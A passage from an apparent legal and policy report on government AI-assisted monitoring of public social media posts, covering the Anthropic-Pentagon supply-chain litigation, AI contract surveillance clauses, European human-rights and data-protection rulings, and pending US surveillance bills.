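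On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

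Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the statute was aimed at sabotage and deception, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both stand, because the statute in the California case defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full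 court will take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

The September ruling makes it riskier for companies to keep restrictions on surveillance, though it does not force any company to drop them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might not be able to take that risk.

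### What the clauses say about public posts

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, one day after Anthropic's refusal. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two surveillance clauses on March 2, after critics objected to the first version.

| Terms | What they forbid | Do they cover public posts? |
|---|---|---|
| X's developer agreement | Surveillance, protest monitoring and political profiling, unless X approves | Yes |
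| Meta's developer terms | Surveillance, including data processing for law enforcement | Yes |
| Anthropic's contract terms | "Mass surveillance of Americans" | Probably, for profiles of many people |
| OpenAI's February clause | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" | Probably not |
| OpenAI's March clauses | "Deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans | Arguably |

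The February clause mentions only private information, so a government lawyer could easily argue that it doesn't cover public posts. The March clauses are broader. They apply to monitoring Americans, "including" with personal data the government buys, which suggests that purchased data is just one example of what they cover.

But the March clauses begin with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so the government could argue that they forbid only unlawful surveillance. Analyzing public posts is mostly lawful. EFF also objects to the word "deliberate", because agencies often obtain Americans' data incidentally while looking for something else. An agency that collected every post about a topic could argue that it obtained Americans' posts incidentally.

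Anthropic's phrase "mass surveillance" has similar gaps, since neither the appeals court's account of the contract nor Amodei's statement defines it. Amodei's examples are purchased records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. His reasoning applies equally well to posts, which are also scattered and mostly harmless individually. Ranking a million Americans by inferred politics would count as mass surveillance in any ordinary sense of the term. Searching the same people's accounts for explicit threats is harder to classify, because the search need not reveal much about anyone who hasn't made a threat.

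Both companies' wording also protects only Americans. OpenAI's refers to "U.S. persons and nationals", and surveillance law generally uses "U.S. persons" to mean citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover foreign students. The agreement is with the Defense Department, but ICE, USCIS and the State Department run most of the federal programs that monitor posts.

The officials who use the software are the first to interpret these clauses. OpenAI may be able to check on them, because it runs the models on its own cloud service, controls the safety software and has staff with security clearances working on the project. It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, notes that contractors usually can't leave a contract just because the government has breached it. The published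 wording also doesn't settle what happens if OpenAI's safety software blocks a lawful use. A judge might eventually decide, but only if the company or the government took the dispute to court.

### Whether suppliers should set the limits

Companies can act much faster than Congress, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days. A supplier that runs its own models may also notice misuse that no outsider would see, and a company knows what its software does badly. The ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court, stressing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

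The strongest objection to these limits is that nobody elected the companies that set them. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in the Washington case, says a company may decline the government's business but should not keep a "private veto over lawful operations" after its product becomes part of military systems. The same objection would apply if a company forbade something most voters wanted, such as searching public posts for planned attacks. A company's terms can also change without a public vote when its owners or finances change.

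Some people who want strict limits dislike relying on companies to set them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the world should not have to depend on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Matthew Guariglia told a House committee on behalf of EFF that Congress has to step in when the military tries to override companies' guardrails (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). The dispute also helped prompt the AI Guardrails Act, a Senate bill to limit military uses of AI.

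Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken any limit a supplier sets. An agency can run one on its own computers, where the developer can't see how the model is used or switch it off. A license may still forbid surveillance, but the developer would have trouble detecting a violation.

Sorting posts by topic or tone doesn't require the best model available, so losing access to one might not affect an agency much. Model quality matters more for identifying anonymous authors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, a downloadable model confidently named the wrong person far more often than Claude Fable 5.2 did. If a supplier's refusal led an agency to switch to a weaker model, it might keep monitoring the same people and mistakenly accuse more of them.

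## How European law treats systematic collection of public posts

In American Fourth Amendment cases, the government usually wins once it shows that a post was public. European courts treat that fact as only one consideration. An agency that systematically collects and keeps public information about people generally has to justify doing so. Many agencies can, and intelligence services get more freedom than police or tax inspectors.

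The broadest protection comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Article 8 protects private life, and Article 10 protects free expression. People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court.

### Public facts in a government file

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000). As a student in the 1940s, Aurel Rotaru wrote letters protesting the loss of free expression under the new communist regime, and a court convicted him of insulting behavior. After communism fell, he learned that Romania's intelligence service held a file on his studies, politics and criminal record. The file also linked him to a far-right movement, because the service had confused him with another man of the same name.

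Romania's government argued that these facts concerned Rotaru's public life, and that he had given up his anonymity by taking part in politics and publishing pamphlets. The court rejected this and held that public information can fall within private life when it is "systematically collected and stored in files held by the authorities", especially if it concerns the distant past. The court applied the same rule to Swedish security police files in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* in 2006.

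The rule resembles the mosaic theory, but judges can apply it without counting observations, because merely storing the information interferes with private life. The activists in *Laird*, who complained that the Army had watched them and kept files, would have had a much stronger claim before the European Court of Human Rights.

An interference can still be lawful if the government passes three tests:

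- **Legality.** National law must authorize the interference. People must be able to find that law and foresee roughly how officials will use it, and it must protect them against arbitrary decisions.
- **Legitimate aim.** The government must be pursuing a goal the Convention recognizes, such as preventing crime.
- **Necessity.** The interference must meet a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to the aim, and the government must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it. Judges leave national authorities some room to decide this for themselves.

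Romania failed the first test. Its law did not say what kinds of information the service could record, about whom, or for how long.

### Sixty-six entries on a peace activist

In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case closer to a modern monitoring program. John Catt, born in 1925, had attended peace demonstrations since 1948. He joined protests against an arms factory in Brighton, some of which involved serious disorder, but he was never convicted of an offense. In 2010, he asked the police for their information on him and received 66 entries from an "Extremism database". Most gave his name, birth date and address and noted that he had been present. Thirteen did not concern the factory, including one about a trade union conference.

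The UK Supreme Court had ruled four to one for the police. Lord Sumption considered the invasion of privacy minor because Catt had acted openly in public places to draw attention to a cause. A government could make much the same argument about someone who posts political opinions. Privacy International, a campaign group, warned the Strasbourg court that this approach would permit monitoring large amounts of social media.

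The Strasbourg judges considered collection and retention separately. They accepted that police often have to collect intelligence before they can judge its value, and that Catt had publicly aligned himself with a violent protest group. But they saw no pressing need to keep his data. The rules set no maximum retention period, and the police had refused, without giving reasons, to delete the entries, although they had concluded he was not a threat. The entries also revealed political opinions, which get extra protection. The judges inferred that keeping the entries "must have had a 'chilling effect'", without requiring Catt to prove he had stopped protesting.

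An agency collecting a million people's posts could cite the Court's point about intelligence, but almost none of those people would have associated with a violent group. It would also struggle to justify keeping scores for the thousands of people it had wrongly flagged and then cleared. However, the Court accepted that the database itself served a legitimate aim and considered only whether the police needed Catt's data.

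### From a Telegram channel to an arrest

In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow subway with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner. Police found photographs and a video of this on a public Telegram channel while routinely monitoring the internet, according to Lexploria's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). They used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and a court fined him for not giving advance notice of a one-man demonstration.

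In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The court saw no pressing social need to use intrusive facial recognition against him, and warned that using it this way could discourage others from protesting.

Like the American programs, *Glukhin v. Russia* involved public posts, software and an arrest, but the judges focused more on facial recognition than on the monitoring that led police to the video. Cocito (2024) notes that the Court called the technology highly intrusive but left room for its use under detailed rules with strong safeguards.

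### Germany: viewing a page and compiling a file

In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a law that let the domestic intelligence agency of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia secretly monitor the internet. The court struck down the provision because it also covered private communications, but held that officials generally do not interfere with anyone's rights by viewing an open website, joining an open mailing list or watching an open chat room.

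Officials may, however, interfere with "informational self-determination", people's right to decide how others use their personal data, if they deliberately compile and store what they find, perhaps analyze it using other data, and thereby create a special risk to the person concerned. They then need a statute that authorizes the interference. Under this approach, an officer could read a suspect's public page without one, but an agency that compiled profiles of a million authors would probably need one. The court did not say exactly how much compiling creates a special risk.

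In 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg link their databases and search them with analysis software. Hesse's police used their system thousands of times a year, according to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The systems mainly drew on police files, but much of the court's reasoning could apply to public posts.

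The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) held that automated analysis can be a separate interference from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about a person. American courts have mostly declined to treat the analysis of lawfully collected data as a separate search. The Federal Constitutional Court also observed that the older rules on reusing data dated from a time when people did most of the work, which limited what the police could learn. Those rules may be enough if a statute limits the software to what officers could realistically have found by slower means. Otherwise, the government needs a stronger justification. This is close to what Bankston and Soltani wanted American courts to do, since it gives legal weight to the practical limits that automation removes.

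The judges listed features that make an analysis more or less intrusive:

| Feature | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Social network data excluded | System connected to the internet |
| People covered | Suspects and their close contacts | People with no link to any wrongdoing |
| Search | Search terms based on a known case | An open search for statistical patterns |
| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A machine's rating of how dangerous a person is |
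| Software | A few fixed steps | AI that develops its own profiles |

The police can justify a serious interference only with specific facts that point to a danger to something as important as life or liberty, and to the people likely to be involved. Software that scores a million authors for hostility would be highly intrusive by every criterion, and the police usually have no such facts when they start a program to find unknown threats. A legislature can allow earlier, preventive analysis only if it limits the data and methods and expressly excludes self-learning systems.

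The judges accepted that more effective policing is a legitimate goal, and that an interference is less serious when software discards non-matching data within seconds. They still declared Hamburg's provision void. The police there had never used it, but the judges assessed the law by what it allowed. An American court would probably have asked first whether anyone had standing to sue.

### France's trial of algorithms for tax fraud

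France has written a law specifically for the mass analysis of public posts. In December 2019, its parliament authorized a three-year trial in which tax and customs authorities could collect posts and listings in bulk and use software to look for certain kinds of fraud, such as an undeclared business or a false claim to live abroad. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had warned that officials would reverse their usual practice by collecting data about everyone first and looking for suspects afterwards.

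The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld most of the plan that month. It accepted that indiscriminate collection on this scale interfered with privacy and could affect free expression, but thought the fight against tax fraud justified it under the conditions in the law:

- The software could use only what people had deliberately made public about themselves. The Council read this to exclude anything behind a password or registration.
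- It could not use facial recognition.
- Officials had to delete sensitive or plainly irrelevant data within five days. They could keep data that might help prove an offense for up to a year, or until the end of any proceedings, and had to delete everything else within 30 days.
- Officials had to assess each person's situation before opening a case, and could not rely on the software's results alone.

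The Council struck down one proposed use of the software, on people who had ignored a formal demand to file a tax return. The tax office already knew who those people were, so it had no good reason to collect everyone's posts to find them. An American judge would struggle to reach that result under the Fourth Amendment if collecting public posts is not a search.

In December 2023, parliament extended the trial and allowed the authorities to collect content that people can see only after registering for an account. This removed one of the limits the Council had relied on four years earlier. That limit mattered because many large platforms show little to visitors who aren't logged in. The law requires the government to report on the trial to parliament and the CNIL, but there seem to be no published figures on how much unpaid tax the authorities recovered because of posts.

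### Britain's lighter rules for public datasets

The United Kingdom loosened its rules in 2024. Its intelligence services, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, keep "bulk personal datasets", which mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act created an easier procedure for datasets in which people have a "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy.

| Step | Ordinary bulk dataset | "Low or no" expectation of privacy |
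|---|---|---|
| Decision | A minister issues a warrant | The head of the service, or an official acting for them, authorizes it |
| Purpose | National security, serious crime or certain economic interests | Any of the service's functions |
| Independent check | A judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) approves the warrant | A commissioner approves the dataset, or a category to which the service can then add datasets |
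| Duration | 12 months; six before the Act | 12 months |

In urgent cases, the service can begin using a dataset under the lighter procedure and seek the commissioner's approval afterwards.

To decide whether a dataset qualifies, the service considers the nature of the data, how far people made it public themselves, whether an editor reviewed it, how widely known it is, and whether others already use it. A collection of news articles would qualify easily. Political posts are harder to classify because their authors made them public, but no editor reviewed them and they can reveal sensitive opinions.

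Lord Anderson, a barrister who reviewed the plans in 2023, supported a lighter procedure. The services had complained that the old one slowed their use of material freely available to companies and researchers, including material for training AI. Civil liberties groups objected that "low or no" was vague enough to cover large collections of social media posts, and that harmless-looking data becomes more revealing in bulk. *Rotaru* supports the second objection, because the Strasbourg judges were more concerned about systematic storage, while the Act's test depends heavily on whether the data is public. The services must still act proportionately and comply with the Convention.

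### EU law and its exemption for national security

The EU's police data directive, which member states had to write into national law by May 2018, requires police to set time limits for deleting or reviewing personal data. It lets them process data that reveals political opinions or religion only when strictly necessary, and only on certain grounds, one of which is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data. This ground resembles the American public exposure rule, but police must still show that the processing is strictly necessary.

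The exception probably does not cover everything that software can infer. In 2022, the EU's highest court held that information counts as sensitive data if someone can deduce a sensitive trait from it. The court was applying the general data protection rules, not the police directive, but the two use similar terms. Police who inferred someone's political party from posts about other subjects would therefore struggle to rely on the exception. American courts have not yet accepted a comparable argument.

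The directive also generally forbids decisions that seriously harm a person and are based only on automated processing, unless a law allows them and gives the person a right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act adds outright bans, which have applied since February 2, 2025. It prohibits using AI to predict from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. It also prohibits using AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Inferring people's politics from biometric data such as their faces is banned too, but this ban doesn't cover inferences from what people write. A ban on "social scoring" could cover an agency that rated people by their posts and then treated them worse in an unrelated setting.

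Police software that profiles people during criminal investigations is generally "high-risk" under the Act, which means extra testing, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Neither law covers national security. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. In 2020, the EU's highest court limited a related exemption, ruling that governments must follow EU privacy law when they order telecom companies to keep data or hand it over for national security. The ruling does little to protect people who post publicly, because an intelligence service can often collect their posts without such an order.

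### Whether the rules have stopped anything

A case note on *Glukhin* reposted by barnoldlaw (2023) accuses the Strasbourg Court of "procedural fetishism". It argues that by focusing on safeguards, the Court makes mass surveillance look legitimate once a government has written the right rules. The Court's 2021 ruling on British communications surveillance partly supports this criticism, since the judges found violations but accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk with adequate safeguards.

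The rules have nevertheless stopped some monitoring. In November 2020, the Dutch defense minister halted an army unit that had used social media and other open sources to follow unrest during the pandemic. The newspaper *NRC* had exposed the unit, which had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data about Dutch citizens. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview AI, which built its face recognition database from photographs scraped from the web. It is hard to find an American case about public posts in which an agency had to stop collecting them because no statute authorized the collection.

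Governments often respond to an adverse decision by writing a new law. According to the Council of Europe's *Rotaru v. Romania*, Romania moved its communist-era secret police files to a civilian body and strictly regulated access to them in 2008, eight years after the judgment in that case. On the day of the 2023 German ruling, Bavaria's interior minister said he would seek a legal basis for his own state's police analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). In January 2022, the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Within six months, EU lawmakers changed Europol's rules to let it keep much of that data.

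Replacing a law takes time and forces the government to defend its plans in public, as happened in Germany in 2026. The federal government wants to let police search the internet for faces and analyze large amounts of data automatically. Jennissen (2026) warns in *KI für alle* that federal and state plans would turn the internet into a police database. Opinions at a parliamentary hearing in September ranged from support to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, said automated analysis was probably the most powerful tool the legislature had considered in 25 years.

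Martina Link, vice president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, welcomed the bills. She said that by using an outside service such as the face search engine PimEyes, police would avoid collecting and storing public photographs themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver objects that such services break the same rule, so the police would be relying on someone else's violation. The Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), dated October 20, describes the analysis powers as still only planned.

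The government has moved faster on intelligence. On November 13, the Bundestag passed a broad reform of the intelligence services' powers by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026). The reform is also meant to implement earlier constitutional rulings. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that lawmakers used a sense of urgency to avoid many of the usual legal requirements for the services' new AI powers. They also criticize the different limits for the foreign and domestic services because they think the domestic service needs stricter control.

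## Bills and proposals for new limits

Congress could write a law specifically about the bulk collection of public posts, as France's parliament did. The main surveillance bills before Congress deal mostly with data that agencies buy or demand from companies. The one that most clearly covers public posts applies only to the Defense Department. None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber on its own by early December 2026.

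### Paying for data

In March 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. It would add privacy limits and renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary from Representative Lofgren's office, lists the private data for which federal law enforcement would need a warrant: location information, web browsing, search and chatbot records, and data from cars. It does not list public posts. The House version went to the Judiciary and Intelligence committees in March, according to BillTrack50, and no vote seems to have followed.

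Title II of the bill is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The House passed an earlier version in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4082* links it to another House bill from this Congress, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act.

Title II would forbid federal law enforcement agencies to pay for personal data about Americans, or about anyone who was in the United States when the data was created. It would therefore protect foreign students, whom the Privacy Act does not cover. The ban would include subscription fees and payments for services that come with data, so it would apply to the contractors who monitor posts for ICE.

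"Personal data" includes data derived from other data, such as a political score. It excludes anything lawfully available through government records or "widely distributed media", a phrase the bill does not define. An agency could argue that a post on X qualifies, but that reading would make a more detailed exception in the same bill nearly pointless, and courts usually avoid such readings.

The exception for "lawfully obtained public data" requires that the seller obtained the data legally and "reasonably understood" it to have been "voluntarily made available to the general public" by the person it concerns. The seller, and every earlier company in the chain, must swear to this under penalty of perjury. With those statements, an agency could still buy an archive of public posts, or political scores that the vendor derived only from public posts.

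The exception would not cover everything that monitoring tools use:

- **Posts by other people.** If a friend publishes a photo of someone at a march, the person in the photo has not made it public.
- **Mixed profiles.** A vendor could not rely on the exception for a profile that combines posts with data from private sources, as some of the tools ICE has licensed may do.
- **Biometric information.** This includes face templates, though not ordinary photographs.
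- **Location information.** The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as location calculated from a radio signal. If so, a GPS tag on a photo might qualify, but a city that a model guessed from a complaint about a "hook turn" would not.

A separate rule on queries would forbid federal law enforcement staff to search personal data for records about "particular covered persons" unless they have a court order or the person's consent, or are helping someone whose life or safety is in danger. The rule has no exception for public data, so read literally, it could stop an FBI agent from looking up a suspect's posts. A court would probably limit it to purchased data, because it appears among the procedures for handling purchases.

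The bill would bar officials from using illegally purchased data as evidence, even in an immigration hearing, and contains no good-faith exception. It would become part of the Stored Communications Act, which already lets people sue the government over willful violations. State and local police could keep buying data, but would have to publish yearly figures on what they bought.

The ban has two large gaps. It doesn't cover an agency that scrapes posts with its own staff, because the agency isn't buying them. Companies could also still volunteer data other than location without a warrant, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

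The bill may protect public posts more, perhaps unintentionally, when an agency is gathering foreign intelligence. Officials would need a court order or emergency authorization before targeting an American, or anyone in the United States, to acquire "communications content". The bill lists this content separately from information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, so the term could include public posts. A summary from Senator Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), describes a similar rule for searching stored intelligence data, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and cybersecurity. However, a court might find it absurd to require a warrant for something anyone can read. Software that collects everyone's posts also arguably targets nobody in particular, so the requirement might not apply to it.

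Lee's office says the bill would also make it easier to sue over surveillance conducted under the Act or other authority. A person with a reasonable basis to believe that the surveillance had violated their rights, or was about to, would count as injured. This would loosen the rule from *Amnesty*. But the Supreme Court said in *TransUnion* that Congress cannot create an injury merely by declaring one, so courts might not accept the bill's definition.

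### A warrant rule that exempts what people publish

Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced the *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) in April. Its definition of a search appears to restrict monitoring programs, since it includes surveillance "through human, digital, or automated means" that collects information about a specific person's "social media usage". According to *Representatives Massie, Boebert Introduce Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026), from Boebert's office, both federal and local agencies would need a warrant.

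The exceptions remove most of that protection for public posts. One allows the "collection or analysis" of information that someone has lawfully published or voluntarily made available "to a public audience", unless the agency has to get around privacy settings or other access controls. Another allows officials to collect users' posts if the public can clearly see them without "special access or tools". The argument that a language model is a special tool seems weak, because the phrase describes how people reach the content rather than what an agency does with it, and the first exception permits analysis anyway.

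The bill is stricter about some other public information. Police would need consent or a warrant to collect or analyze license plate records or faces captured in public places. An agency might therefore need a warrant to run facial recognition on online photos of a march, although it could read the captions without one.

The bill would let an officer who is lawfully present somewhere act without a warrant on evidence in "plain view", but only if he did not use "enhanced surveillance technology or systematic monitoring". The exceptions for published information contain no such condition. If Congress added it there, an officer could still read a suspect's page without a warrant, but a standing program to score everyone would probably need one.

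Buying posts might be riskier for an agency than scraping them. The bill requires a warrant for access to personal information held by companies, including data brokers. Unlike the general warrant rule above it, that paragraph does not mention the exceptions. A court might still apply them, but an agency would find it harder to defend buying posts that their authors had deleted.

Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* calls the right to sue officials the bill's second major component. The bill lets people sue over violations of their Fourth Amendment rights but does not mention violations of its own rules. If courts continue to hold that reading public posts is not a search, the new right would help few people whose posts an agency had scored. The bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Surveillance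 Accountability Act*, and does not seem to have moved since.

### AI monitoring by the military

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people or groups in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis".

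This rule applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". The bill has no exception for publicly available information, so the rule covers public posts, purchased records and private messages. The secretary of defense could waive the bill's limit on autonomous weapons, but not its limit on surveillance. The bill protects foreigners in the United States as well as citizens, and it would bind the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

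A second sentence forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, which leaves the same loophole as the Defense Department's existing manual.

The bill does not say who could enforce it. Congress or an inspector general could investigate a violation, but someone whose posts the military had scored would face the usual problems in establishing standing to sue. The bill also does not cover ICE, the State Department or the police, which run most of the known programs.

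In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that it would bar the Defense Department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Senior officials would also have to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress of them.

### Bills about censorship and protesters

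Some other bills regulate what officials do about speech after they find it. *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026) describes the bipartisan JAWBONE Act, which would create a right to sue officials who pressure broadcasters, online services or AI companies to act against lawful speech. The act would apply if an agency found a hostile post and pressured the platform to remove it, but not if the agency only added the author to a list.

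Representative Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). The bill could matter for monitoring because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people cannot sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation unless Congress allows it. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the monitoring violated the First Amendment, which is difficult if the agency has only read and scored posts.

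Senate Democrats have proposed a bill in response to reports that federal agents were cataloging protesters. Biometric Update's *Senate Democrats seek to bar ICE, CBP from using facial recognition tech* says the bill would stop ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using facial recognition and other biometric tools. Under the bill, the two agencies could still identify protesters from what they write.

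| Proposal | Agencies | What it restricts | Main exceptions | Remedy | Does it cover public posts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in the Government Surveillance Reform Act | Federal law enforcement | Paying for personal data | Public data, with sworn statements; legal process; consent to a background check | Exclusion of evidence; possibly lawsuits | Mostly no |
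| Intelligence rules in the Government Surveillance Reform Act | Federal agencies gathering foreign intelligence | Targeting people in the United States, or searching for their communications, without a court order | Emergencies; consent and cybersecurity for searches | Easier standing; internal discipline | Unclear |
| Surveillance Accountability Act | Federal, state and local | Searches, and access to data held by companies | Published information; plain view; consent; emergencies | Lawsuits over Fourth Amendment violations | Mostly no |
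| AI Guardrails Act | Defense Department | AI monitoring without an individualized legal basis | None for surveillance | None stated | Yes |

### The million accounts under the bills

Whether any of these bills would stop an agency from monitoring a million accounts depends on which agency it is and how it gets the posts.

If ICE scraped the posts itself, the ban on buying data would not apply. If it bought them, it would need the sworn statements and might have to reject a tool that mixed in private data. Either way, ICE could store the posts, classify them and produce its list of 10,089 flagged accounts, because scoring everyone is not a search for particular people.

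Under the rule on queries, a reviewer who calls up one flagged author's posts from a purchased archive might need a court order, because the reviewer is looking for records about a particular person. The bill could then hinder human review more than it hinders the scoring that produced 9,999 false alarms. The reviewer could probably avoid needing an order by opening the author's page on the platform.

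The Surveillance Accountability Act would allow ICE to scrape, analyze and review public online posts. It might stop ICE from identifying authors by their faces or getting their names from a platform without a warrant, but ICE could still use a language model to infer their names from what they wrote. The AI Guardrails Act would not affect ICE.

Under the AI Guardrails Act, a military unit doing the same work would have to stop at the analysis stage. It could perhaps collect the posts with ordinary software, subject to the department's existing rules, but it would lack an individualized basis for using AI to profile almost any of the million people who wrote them. The bill would therefore prevent a neutral search for threats as well as a ranking by political party. The unit might still get the results if another agency ran the software and shared the list, since the bill restricts only the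 department's own use of AI.

### Proposals not yet in a bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress prohibit any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using or buying AI tools that analyze sentiment "across whole populations' online speech". The rule would apply to ICE and many police departments. The group distinguishes this kind of analysis from following one suspect's public posts. Under the rule, the agency in the million-account example could collect the posts but could not use AI to classify them.

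It is less clear whether the agency could look only for threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes these tools as sorting posts into categories such as positive, negative or threatening, so a ban based on its description might cover threat detection. It might not cover some monitoring of immigrants, because the consular officers who check visa applicants' accounts are not usually considered law enforcement.

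In 2019, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the Brennan Center sued on behalf of two documentary film organizations to end the rule that nearly all visa applicants must list their social media accounts. Without those lists, officials would have to work out which accounts belong to whom, and would sometimes get it wrong. The Brennan Center has also recommended that police document a specific, legitimate purpose before they search social media. Police could easily do this for one suspect but would struggle to do it for a million people.

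Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would regulate surveillance of groups much as courts regulate administrative agencies. He proposes in *Virtual Searches* (2022) and earlier articles that a legislature would have to authorize a program that affects many people the police do not suspect. The agency would write rules, let the public comment on them, and apply them evenly to everyone in the group. Courts would check that the agency had done so, and would not have to decide how many posts add up to a search.

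Under Slobogin's proposal, Congress would have to vote on whether ICE may score people's posts, and for what purpose. This would be a significant change for DHS, which bases its authority to use social media on the general missions of its component agencies. Slobogin also thinks the police should need more justification for more intrusive searches, so a list on which fewer than 1% of the people are correctly flagged could justify very little further action.

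The main weakness of Slobogin's scheme is that voters may be happy to authorize surveillance of people they dislike. He requires even treatment to prevent this, since a majority will be more careful about a program that covers everyone. But this requirement does not protect foreign students well, because they cannot vote and Congress may regulate them separately. Legislatures can also loosen a program after they approve it, as France's did when it let tax officials collect posts visible only to registered users.

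### Objections to new limits

Any limit strict enough to stop mass scoring could also stop some useful warnings. In the million-account example, a complete ban would spare the 9,999 harmless people the software flags, but the agency would miss the 90 real threats the software catches. Supporters of limits can point out that official reviews found little value in past programs, and that before January 6, 2021, DHS staff saw warnings but failed to pass them on. The first argument has weakened as software has improved. A better answer is to let agencies search for explicit threats but forbid them to label people's politics. None of the main bills makes that distinction.

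Critics can also object that the key terms are vague. An "individualized, articulable legal basis" could mean evidence about each person, or merely a law that allows the department to look for people like them. A "whole population" could be a country, a city or everyone who used one hashtag. Congress could set a number, such as 1,000 accounts, but an agency could then run many searches of 999 accounts each. Congress might do better to ban a specific result, such as a record of the inferred politics or religion of someone the agency does not suspect of a crime. An auditor could check that more easily, though agencies would probably argue about what counts as political.

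New limits could also hinder ordinary investigations. Biometric Update expects law enforcement and national security officials to say that they sometimes need data quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, concedes that warrants would slow some investigations slightly, but argues that the Fourth Amendment already causes the same delay for house searches, wiretaps and bank records. Bank records are a poor example, since *Miller* held that the amendment does not protect them. The argument is reasonable for private data about a suspect, but a detective should not need a judge's permission to read a public page, and a limit on automated scoring would not require it.

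The last common objection is that private companies and foreign governments could still analyze the same posts. Supporters of limits reply that companies can't arrest or deport anyone. But a private group could run the software and give an agency the names, much as Canary Mission supplied most of the leads on foreign students. A ban on buying data does not cover a free list, and a ban on using AI tools may not cover a list that someone else made with one. To close this gap, Congress would have to restrict how agencies act on such lists while still letting people report real threats.

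### Section 702 and the new Congress

Agencies don't need Section 702 to read public posts, but intelligence officials badly want Congress to renew it, which gives lawmakers who want broader limits something to bargain with. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would extend Section 702 until April 2030 in return for the bill's new rules.

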